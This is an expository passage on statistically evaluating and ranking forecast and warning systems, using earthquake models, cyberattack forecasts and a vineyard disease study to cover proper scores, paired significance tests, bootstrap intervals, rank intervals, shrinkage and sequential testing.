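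A forecaster's expected winnings are positive if the forecast is on the same side of the average forecast as the true probability. The winnings grow as such a forecast moves further from the average, even well past the truth. Suppose the true probability of an earthquake is 0.001 in each of 10,000 cells. One forecaster says 0.001, another says 0.003, and a third says 0, meaning earthquakes are impossible. Over all the cells, the first wins 0.8 units on average, the second loses 4.2, and the third wins the most, 3.3.

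With two forecasters, the score is proper and on average ranks them in the same order as the Brier score. But researchers have also used it to compare several models by betting each against a reference model, and this brings the bias back. If the reference probability is 0.004 and the true probability is 0.001, a forecast of zero scores best on average. Serafini and colleagues confirmed the problem with a realistic map of earthquake probabilities for Italy, which they treated as the truth. When a reference model had probabilities five times too high, scaled-down versions of the map did better than the map itself on both the multi-player score and the score against the reference.

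The choice of score has changed the ranking of real earthquake forecasts. Zechar and Zhuang applied their score to a five-year experiment in California with 31 earthquakes in 314,962 cells. Among forecasts that included aftershocks, the one by Holliday and colleagues came first and the one by Helmstetter and colleagues second. In an earlier comparison based on the log score, the order was reversed, though the difference was not statistically significant.

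### How much data it takes to tell two forecasts apart

Serafini and colleagues also calculated how often a score can identify the better of two forecasts. One forecast gives each of 10,000 cells a probability of 0.001, and the other gives a third of that, so the expected numbers of earthquakes are 10 and 3.3. The researchers take the exact interval for the rate of earthquakes, convert it to an interval for the difference in scores, and call one forecast better only if that interval excludes zero.

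With the Brier score, choosing the higher forecast requires more than 12 earthquakes, and choosing the lower one requires fewer than two. With the log score, the corresponding thresholds are more than 11 and fewer than two. The gambling score in the table uses a reference model that assigns a probability of 0.005.

| True probability | Score | Chooses the true forecast | Chooses the other | No decision |
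|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Brier | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| 0.001 | Log | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| 0.001 | Gambling | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.00033 | Brier | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| 0.00033 | Log | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| 0.00033 | Gambling | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The proper scores almost never lead to the wrong choice between the two forecasts, but their results are usually inconclusive, even though one forecast is three times the other. The gambling score gives a conclusive result only when the lower forecast is right.

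Armstrong's malicious destinations produced about ten events in six or seven months. By the same calculation, if the higher forecast is right, a 90 per cent chance of choosing it takes about 80 expected events with the Brier score and about 60 with the log score. At Armstrong's rate, 60 events would take more than three years. Each forecast here uses one probability for every cell, so the comparison covers only the overall rate, not when or where events happen.

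### Five earthquake models over 15 years

*Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) compared five models for Italy from April 2005 to May 2020. Each day, every model gave the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more expected in each of 8,993 grid cells over the next seven days. SMA and LRWA are weighted averages of the other three models, LM, FCM and LG. The quadratic score applies the Brier formula to counts. Lower is better on both scores.

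| Model | Poisson score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| LRWA | 2.69 | 0.8421 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| SMA | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 |

LRWA ranks first on the Poisson score and LM ranks first on the quadratic score, although both scores favour honest forecasts. The quadratic score weights all decision thresholds equally, and LM does best at the higher ones. The Poisson score gives more weight to low thresholds. Brehmer and colleagues consider these more relevant because decisions about damaging earthquakes involve very low expected counts.

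LM's forecasts are the highest. They usually score worst in weeks without earthquakes and often score best in weeks with them, so LM's rank depends on how many weeks in the record had earthquakes. LM was also well calibrated overall, while SMA, FCM and LG often were not.

The seven-day forecasts overlap, so most earthquakes are counted seven times, and the record's 1,834 counts come from only about 260 earthquakes. LRWA beat LM on the Poisson score by about 0.05 per earthquake, roughly equivalent to giving each one 5 per cent more probability, but the difference was not statistically significant. LRWA was also described only in 2023, after the period ended, so its designers could have known how the other models had done. LM beat LG by much more, 0.93 per earthquake, or roughly two and a half times the probability, and that difference was significant.

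### Why a proper score cannot be equitable

Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a proper score for probabilities cannot also be equitable, meaning that it cannot give all forecasters without skill the same expected result. For example, suppose events happen on 10 per cent of days and a forecaster knows nothing else. Under a proper score, forecasting 10 per cent every day must do better on average than forecasting 40 per cent. But neither forecast has any skill, so an equitable score would have to give both the same expected result.

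The general proof compares slopes. Let S₁(p) be the penalty for stating p when the event happens and S₀(p) the penalty when it doesn't, and let S₁′ and S₀′ be their slopes as p changes. For a forecaster who believes q, the expected penalty is (1 − q)S₀(p) + qS₁(p). Propriety requires its slope to be zero at p = q, whatever q is, so

S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −p / (1 − p)

Equitability requires that any constant forecast gets the same average penalty at the base rate b. The slope of (1 − b)S₀(p) + bS₁(p) must therefore be zero for every p, so

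S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −b / (1 − b)

The first ratio changes with p and the second does not, so no score can satisfy both requirements. The proof covers scores that average a separate penalty for each forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect the same is true of skill scores whose baseline depends on the data, but do not prove it.

As a result, beating one unskilled forecaster does not show skill. With a base rate of 10 per cent, always saying 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25, always saying zero gets 0.10, and always saying 10 per cent gets 0.09. A system that scores 0.095 beats the first two but does worse than always forecasting the base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson recommend comparing a system with the best unskilled forecast, and regard propriety as the more important property for probabilities.

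### Turning probabilities into warnings

A security manager deciding whether to call in extra staff on Tuesday needs more than a probability. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) accept in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* that warnings remain useful when a message must be simple or trigger a clear action. But a system can produce probabilities first and then turn them into warnings.

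The *cost-loss rule* does this. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking when the expected loss without it, p × L, is greater than C. The company should therefore act when p is above C/L. The next table applies the rule to the three-event month, with a loss of $20,000 for each attack on a day without precautions.

| Daily cost of precaution | Act above | Total cost, following the baseline | Following the system, two events on 40% days | Following the system, one event on 40% days |
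|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | $30,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| $2,000 | 10% | $60,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| $4,000 | 20% | $60,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| $10,000 | 50% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The same forecast is worth different amounts to different companies. With one event on the 40 per cent days, the system's log score is below the baseline's, yet a company whose precaution costs $2,000 still saves $10,000 by following the forecast. A company whose precaution costs $1,000 ends up $15,000 worse off than if it had acted every day. If the developers had published only warnings, they would have chosen one threshold for all four companies.

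The rule assumes that the probabilities are reliable. If events happen on only 10 per cent of the days when the system forecasts 40 per cent, a company whose precaution costs $4,000 will waste money by following the rule. Checking this takes time. If there are five such days a month, a year provides 60, which is enough to estimate the true frequency to within about 12 percentage points.

Evaluators who have only warnings can still score them in a way that fits the rule. Taggart and colleagues give a penalty of α for each miss and 1 − α for each false alarm, so forecasters do best by warning whenever the probability of an event is above 1 − α. At α = 0.9, the penalty for a miss is nine times that for a false alarm, and the threshold is 10 per cent. Correct rejections carry no penalty, so evaluators don't have to count them. Forecasters know the threshold in advance, and it doesn't depend on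 what else happens that month.

When forecasters have targets for recall and false alarms, the best threshold for issuing a warning can change with their results so far. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology sets yearly targets for its fire weather warnings: recall must be at least 0.7, and no more than 40 per cent of warnings may be false. Taggart and colleagues point out that if recall is comfortably on target late in the year but too many warnings have been false, the best way to meet both targets is to warn only when a fire weather event is nearly certain. IARPA's milestones for CAUSE combined the same two measures, so teams trying to meet them could have faced the same incentive.

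## Testing whether one system is better, and reporting ranks

When one system scores higher than another, the evaluator has to check whether luck could explain the difference. A test that pairs the results, event by event or month by month, is better than checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap, because both systems faced the same events. Hard or easy months move both scores in the same direction, and pairing removes this shared variation.

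### Comparing hits on the same events

Suppose two invented systems each issue five warnings a month for six months, and every month has four events.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits by System A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Hits by System B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Events only A hit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Events only B hit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

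A has a recall of 0.58 and a pooled F1 of 0.52. B has a recall of 0.42 and a pooled F1 of 0.37.

*McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, ignores the seven events that both systems hit and the seven that both missed, because those events do not show which system is better. That leaves ten events that only one system hit. If the systems were equally good, A would be as likely as B to be the one that hit each of these events. A split at least as uneven as seven to three, in either direction, would then happen 34 per cent of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 5 per cent.

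In a month with four events, this test cannot give a significant result, because the p-value is 12.5 per cent even if one system hits all four and the other hits none. If one system hits every event that the other hits, it must also hit at least six more to bring the p-value below 5 per cent. The *mid-p* version of the test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, requires five more. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version detects real differences considerably less often than the mid-p version, and *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, says that researchers often prefer mid-p in small samples.

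McNemar's test compares only recall, so a system can appear better by issuing more warnings. The test cannot compare precision, because the two systems issue different warnings that cannot be paired.

### Swapping the two systems' outputs

A *permutation test* can compare two systems on any score, including F1. If the systems are equally good, swapping their results for any month should make no difference. For each month, the evaluator either swaps the two systems' warnings and hits or leaves them as they are, then recalculates both pooled F1 scores. The p-value is the share of all possible arrangements in which the gap is at least as large as the real one. The six invented months have 64 arrangements, and 20 of them give a gap of 0.15 or more, so the p-value is 0.31.

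Researchers in other fields often swap smaller units. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) swaps the two systems' answers for each of 900 classified items with probability one half. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, compared two programs that looked for 103 grammatical relations in a text, and shuffled the 86 answers that only one program had given. There were far too many possible arrangements to try them all, so Yeh drew about a million at random. One program had an F1 of 0.475 and the other 0.352, and a lead that large appeared in 1.4 per cent of the shuffles.

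When comparing attack forecasts, it is better to swap the two systems' results by whole weeks or months than by single warnings, because this keeps connected results together. Under one-to-one matching, whether a warning is a hit can depend on the system's other warnings, and a single attack campaign can determine a dozen results at once.

Weather forecasters use the same idea. In *Contingency-table based statistical significance calculations in our Vx*, Bill Moninger describes software at the US weather agency NOAA that follows a method Thomas Hamill published in 1999. The software randomly swaps hourly counts of hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections between two rainfall models, and recalculates the critical success index. It does this 1,000 times. In one comparison of one-hour forecasts, the models scored 0.414 and 0.393 over 5,848 hours, a gap about eleven times its standard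 error. For 22-hour forecasts, the gap was 0.005 over only 118 hours, which was smaller than its standard error.

Moninger also reports that each model's score was correlated from one hour to the next but the difference between the models was not, so the test needed no correction for correlation over time. Tests on attack warnings may need one, because if one system detects a campaign and the other doesn't, the difference persists until the campaign ends.

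Swapping longer blocks leaves fewer arrangements. Three monthly blocks give only eight, so the p-value cannot be below 25 per cent, however large the gap is. Thirteen weekly blocks give 8,192, but weeks are a sensible unit only if campaigns rarely continue from one week into the next. For records with many blocks, *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) gives an algorithm that finds the exact p-value for a difference in F1 without listing every arrangement.

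### A block bootstrap for clustered events

A company can't learn from a p-value how much better one system might be. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) explains that a permutation test directly checks whether chance could produce the difference between two systems' scores, while a paired bootstrap estimates how much that difference varies. The bootstrap therefore also gives an interval for the size of the difference.

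When events are clustered, the evaluator should resample whole blocks of time, a method called the *block bootstrap*. For the six invented months, this means making thousands of artificial records by resampling whole months, keeping both systems' results for each month together. The middle 95 per cent of the differences in pooled F1 (A minus B) runs from −0.04 to 0.30, so A could be slightly worse than B or much better.

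Six blocks are too few for a reliable interval. A fails to lead in 7 per cent of the artificial records, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.14, less than half the permutation test's 0.31. A block that holds a large share of the events is also a problem. More than half of Organisation B's malicious emails came in November, and 34 per cent of bootstrap samples of the seven months would leave November out.

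### A random baseline needs a distribution

When a system is compared with a baseline that issues warnings at random, the evaluator can run the baseline thousands of times and count how often it scores at least as high as the system. The baseline's average score alone is misleading. The invented baseline that picks five of thirty days at random averages an F1 of only 0.15 in a month with four event days, but 12 per cent of its runs reach 0.44 or more.

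The p-value is the number of runs that do at least as well as the system, plus one, divided by the total number of runs plus one. With 100 runs, the p-value can't be below about 1 per cent, and an estimate near 5 per cent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so 10,000 runs are better.

Almukaynizi and colleagues compared DARKMENTION with the average of their baseline's 100 runs. For malicious email at Armstrong, DARKMENTION had a pooled F1 of 0.317, against 0.275 for the baseline. If each of the baseline's warnings had the same independent chance of being a hit, its pooled F1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 from run to run. Roughly a quarter of the runs would then have matched or beaten DARKMENTION.

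A classifier can also have real skill despite a low F1. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) compared F-scores with p-values for many classifiers and data sets. In 7.8 per cent of the experiments the F-score was poor but the p-value was good, and in 0.6 per cent the reverse was true.

### How many events a comparison needs

Suppose one system has a true recall of 0.60 and the other 0.40. An evaluator who wants an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level needs about this many events:

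n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

d is the difference in recall, 0.20, and D is the share of events that only one of the systems hits. If the systems hit events independently, D is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and n is about 100. At four events a month, collecting that many events takes about two years.

Systems that tend to hit the same events need fewer, because they disagree less often by chance:

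| Correlation between the systems' hits | Events only one system hits | Events needed | Months at four a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 100 | 25 |
| 0.38 | 34% | 64 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 28% | 53 | 13 |
| 0.67 | 20% | 37 | 9 |

The last row shows the highest correlation possible with these recalls, which occurs when the better system hits every event the weaker one hits. Yeh measured these correlations for programs that analyse grammar. Two different techniques had a median correlation of 0.38 over ten comparisons. Variants of one technique had correlations of at least 0.50 in 37 of 40 comparisons. Forecasting models that share an attack history probably have correlations more like those of the variants.

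Evaluators get this saving only if they pair the two systems' results. With a correlation of 0.50, the difference must be about 41 per cent larger to reach the same significance level in a test that treats the systems as independent.

The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, so the exact McNemar test needs somewhat more events than the table gives. Clustered events raise the number much further. If attacks come in campaigns of four and the differences between the systems have a correlation of 0.5 within a campaign, a requirement of 100 events rises to 250. Smaller differences also take more events to detect. Separating recalls of 0.55 and 0.45 takes about 390 independent events, or about eight years of data at four events a month.

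### Confidence intervals for ranks

Ranking ten systems involves 45 pairwise comparisons. A *rank interval* for each system summarizes how well the data separate it from the others. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) computed these intervals by simulation in *League Tables and Their Limitations*. They drew a plausible true score for each institution, ranked the institutions on those scores, and repeated this thousands of times. An institution's interval is the middle 95 per cent of its simulated ranks.

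One of their examples covers 17 heart surgeons in New York State, who had each performed between 222 and 762 operations, with between 5 and 33 deaths. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, only five of the surgeons could be placed with confidence in the upper or lower half of the list. In the full state ranking, 46 per cent of surgeons moved from one half to the other within a year, compared with about 50 per cent expected from a random order. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter consider this an inevitable result of ranking people who perform about equally well, though critics took it as a sign that the adjustment was poor.

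Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024) build rank intervals from differences between pairs of systems. *csranks* (2024) describes the steps and the software for their method. The evaluator calculates an interval for the difference between one system and each of its rivals, making the intervals wide enough that, with 95 per cent confidence, they all contain the true differences at once. A rival is clearly better or clearly worse if its interval excludes zero. If one of nine rivals is clearly better and three are clearly worse, the system ranks between second and seventh. The software can also list every system that might belong in the true top three, which would suit a programme with money for three teams.

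These intervals rely on a bootstrap and are only approximately right in small samples. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives intervals that are valid for any sample size, but they apply to shares of a total, such as votes for political parties. In a month with four events, the exact McNemar test cannot distinguish any two systems by recall, so in a ranking of ten systems, every interval runs from first to tenth.

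Systems can differ in quality even when their rank intervals are wide. Marshall and Spiegelhalter's *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* found substantial and significant differences in live birth rates among 52 British clinics, but great uncertainty about the clinics' ranks.

### Correcting for many systems

The *Bonferroni correction* is the simplest way to allow for the greater chance of a lucky result when comparing many systems. It divides the 5 per cent level by the number of comparisons. An evaluator who tests nine systems against one baseline would need a p-value below 0.56 per cent, which takes at least nine events that one system hit and the other missed, with none the other way round. Deb and colleagues had 339 possible sentiment signals, so testing each against the baseline would take at least 14 such events. Armstrong had only 26 malicious destinations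 in 17 months.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when systems produce similar warnings, because near-copies add few independent chances of a lucky win. A permutation test can account for this similarity. The evaluator repeatedly shuffles the ten systems' outputs among the ten names within each month, each time recording the winner's lead in pooled F1. The real winner's lead is significant if it is larger than 95 per cent of the leads recorded after shuffling.

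A company that decided in advance which two systems to compare needs neither correction. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter make a similar point about parents choosing between two or three local schools.

### Shrinking monthly scores

An evaluator who has to publish a figure every month can make it less erratic by moving it towards the long-run mean. This is called *shrinkage*, and figures for months with few events move furthest. For example, DARKMENTION hit 16 of 48 malicious email events at Armstrong over three months, a mean recall of 0.333, which we use here as the long-run mean in place of a longer record.

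The evaluator also has to decide how much the true recall varies from month to month. This is hard to estimate from the three observed recalls, which vary no more than expected by chance. A standard deviation of 0.10 is a reasonable assumption. The mean recall of 0.333 then has the same weight as 0.333 × 0.667 / 0.10² − 1 = 21.2 extra events, and the shrunken recall is (hits + 21.2 × 0.333) / (events + 21.2).

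| Month (2017) | Events | Hits | Recall | Shrunken recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 24 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| August | 11 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| September | 13 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The apparent fall between July and September shrinks from 0.19 to 0.08. *Exploring variation in quality of care and clinical outcomes between neonatal units* describes official British hospital death rates of this kind, "stabilised" to allow for chance, which affects small hospitals most.

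Shrinkage can hide a breakdown. If DARKMENTION had stopped working and hit none of four events, its shrunken recall for the month would still be 0.28, and it would be 0.28 again the next month unless the evaluator updated the mean. Evaluators should therefore report the raw counts beside the shrunken score.

Shrinkage also does not make an unreliable ranking reliable. In Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's data on teenage conceptions in Scotland, it made the estimate for each health board more accurate but the ranks even more uncertain, because it brought the estimates closer together. The effect was especially strong for the Western Isles, which had only six conceptions.

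### Looking again every month

Separate monthly tests can miss a small advantage that persists for years. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, likewise warn that yearly checks of Dutch intensive care units may miss a raised death rate that is not due to chance. Adding each month to a growing record avoids this problem, but an evaluator who tests the record every month and stops at the first significant result has many chances to get a false positive. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated that testing a growing record ten times, each at the 5 per cent level, gives a 19 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

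A *sequential test* accounts for repeated looks at the results. Abraham Wald developed such tests in the 1940s, and one version works like a series of bets. The evaluator names in advance the system they expect to be better, say A, and starts a running total at 1. They multiply the total by 1.38 whenever only A hits an event, and by 0.62 whenever only B does. If the systems are equally good, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the total does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent, however often the evaluator looks.

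After the six invented months, with seven events going to A and three to B, the total is only 2.3. If the true recalls were 0.60 and 0.40 and the hits were independent, the total would take about 80 events on average to reach 20, and could take far longer with bad luck. Counting the events in a campaign as separate bets would make the total jump too easily, so each campaign should count as a single bet.

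Earthquake forecasters also add up evidence over successive periods. *Ranking some global forecasts with the Kagan information score* (Bird, 2018) ranks four worldwide models over three years. The score measures how well a model's map matches where earthquakes occurred. Bird adds up the scores and their covariances over consecutive test periods to estimate the significance of each ranking. The ranking stayed the same throughout, and Bird concludes that testing should continue. GEAR1, which combines past earthquakes with data on how the Earth's crust is deforming, beat the two models it was made from. Researchers had expected this result, so it is stronger evidence than a winner picked out afterwards. *Prospective Evaluation of Global Earthquake Forecast Models* (Strader, Werner and colleagues, 2018) had two years of results and describes them in its subtitle as "preliminary support".

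### A test year with eight events

Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, show how to report a comparison when there are few events. They forecast periods of mildew risk at one vineyard three to seven days ahead, using fungicide treatments as the record of risk. The test year, 2023, had eight events. Two neural networks with only the date as input each detected seven, and a baseline that used past rates for each month detected six.

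The researchers give these results mainly as counts, 7/8 and 6/8, and say that a difference of one event does not establish that one model is better. They support this with Wilson intervals for recall of 0.53 to 0.98 and 0.41 to 0.93. A paired test would be more direct, and it leads to the same conclusion. If the networks detected every event the baseline did and one more, the McNemar p-value is 1.

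They also ran each network five times with different random starting values. Both networks detected seven events in every run, so the table gives 7.0 ± 0.0. The researchers point out that repeating the training adds no events, so the ± 0.0 does not mean the result is nearly certain. Hafsati and Loughzali likewise refuse to substitute variation between training runs for a test across meetings.

Even the number of events depended on the gap the researchers required between them. They counted a new event only after at least five days without risk. Requiring three days would have given nine events, and requiring seven days would have given only three events.

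### Should a ranking wait for enough events?

Requiring a minimum number of events would prevent the least reliable rankings. New York published surgeons' names only if they had performed more than 200 operations at one hospital, and the NOAA software gives no error bar for fewer than ten forecast times. For warning systems, the minimum could be based on the smallest difference that matters. If that difference is 0.60 against 0.40, the minimum is between 37 and 100 events, depending on how often the systems hit the same events.

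This would take a long time when attacks are rare. At Armstrong's rate of about 1.5 malicious destinations a month, 37 events take two years and 100 take more than five. A research programme like CAUSE has to decide which teams to keep at the end of each phase, and it can't postpone that decision until enough attacks have occurred.

A programme can choose between two systems without a significant result. With 24 events and true recalls of 0.60 and 0.40, the better of two independent systems will have more hits about 90 per cent of the time and fewer about 6 per cent of the time. A test at the 5 per cent level would detect the difference in only about a quarter of such records. If the programme must choose one and they cost the same, it should choose the one with more hits. If one is a free baseline and the other is expensive, it has good reason to ask for stronger evidence before paying.

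A programme can therefore make its decision on schedule and still withhold numbered ranks until it has enough events. Until then, it can publish each system's hits and warnings every month, along with the number of events and systems tried. In a six-month report on the two invented systems, it could state that A hit 14 of 24 events and B hit 10, with 30 warnings each. It would give A's lead in F1 as 0.15, with a rough interval of −0.04 to 0.30, and list both systems as possibly first.
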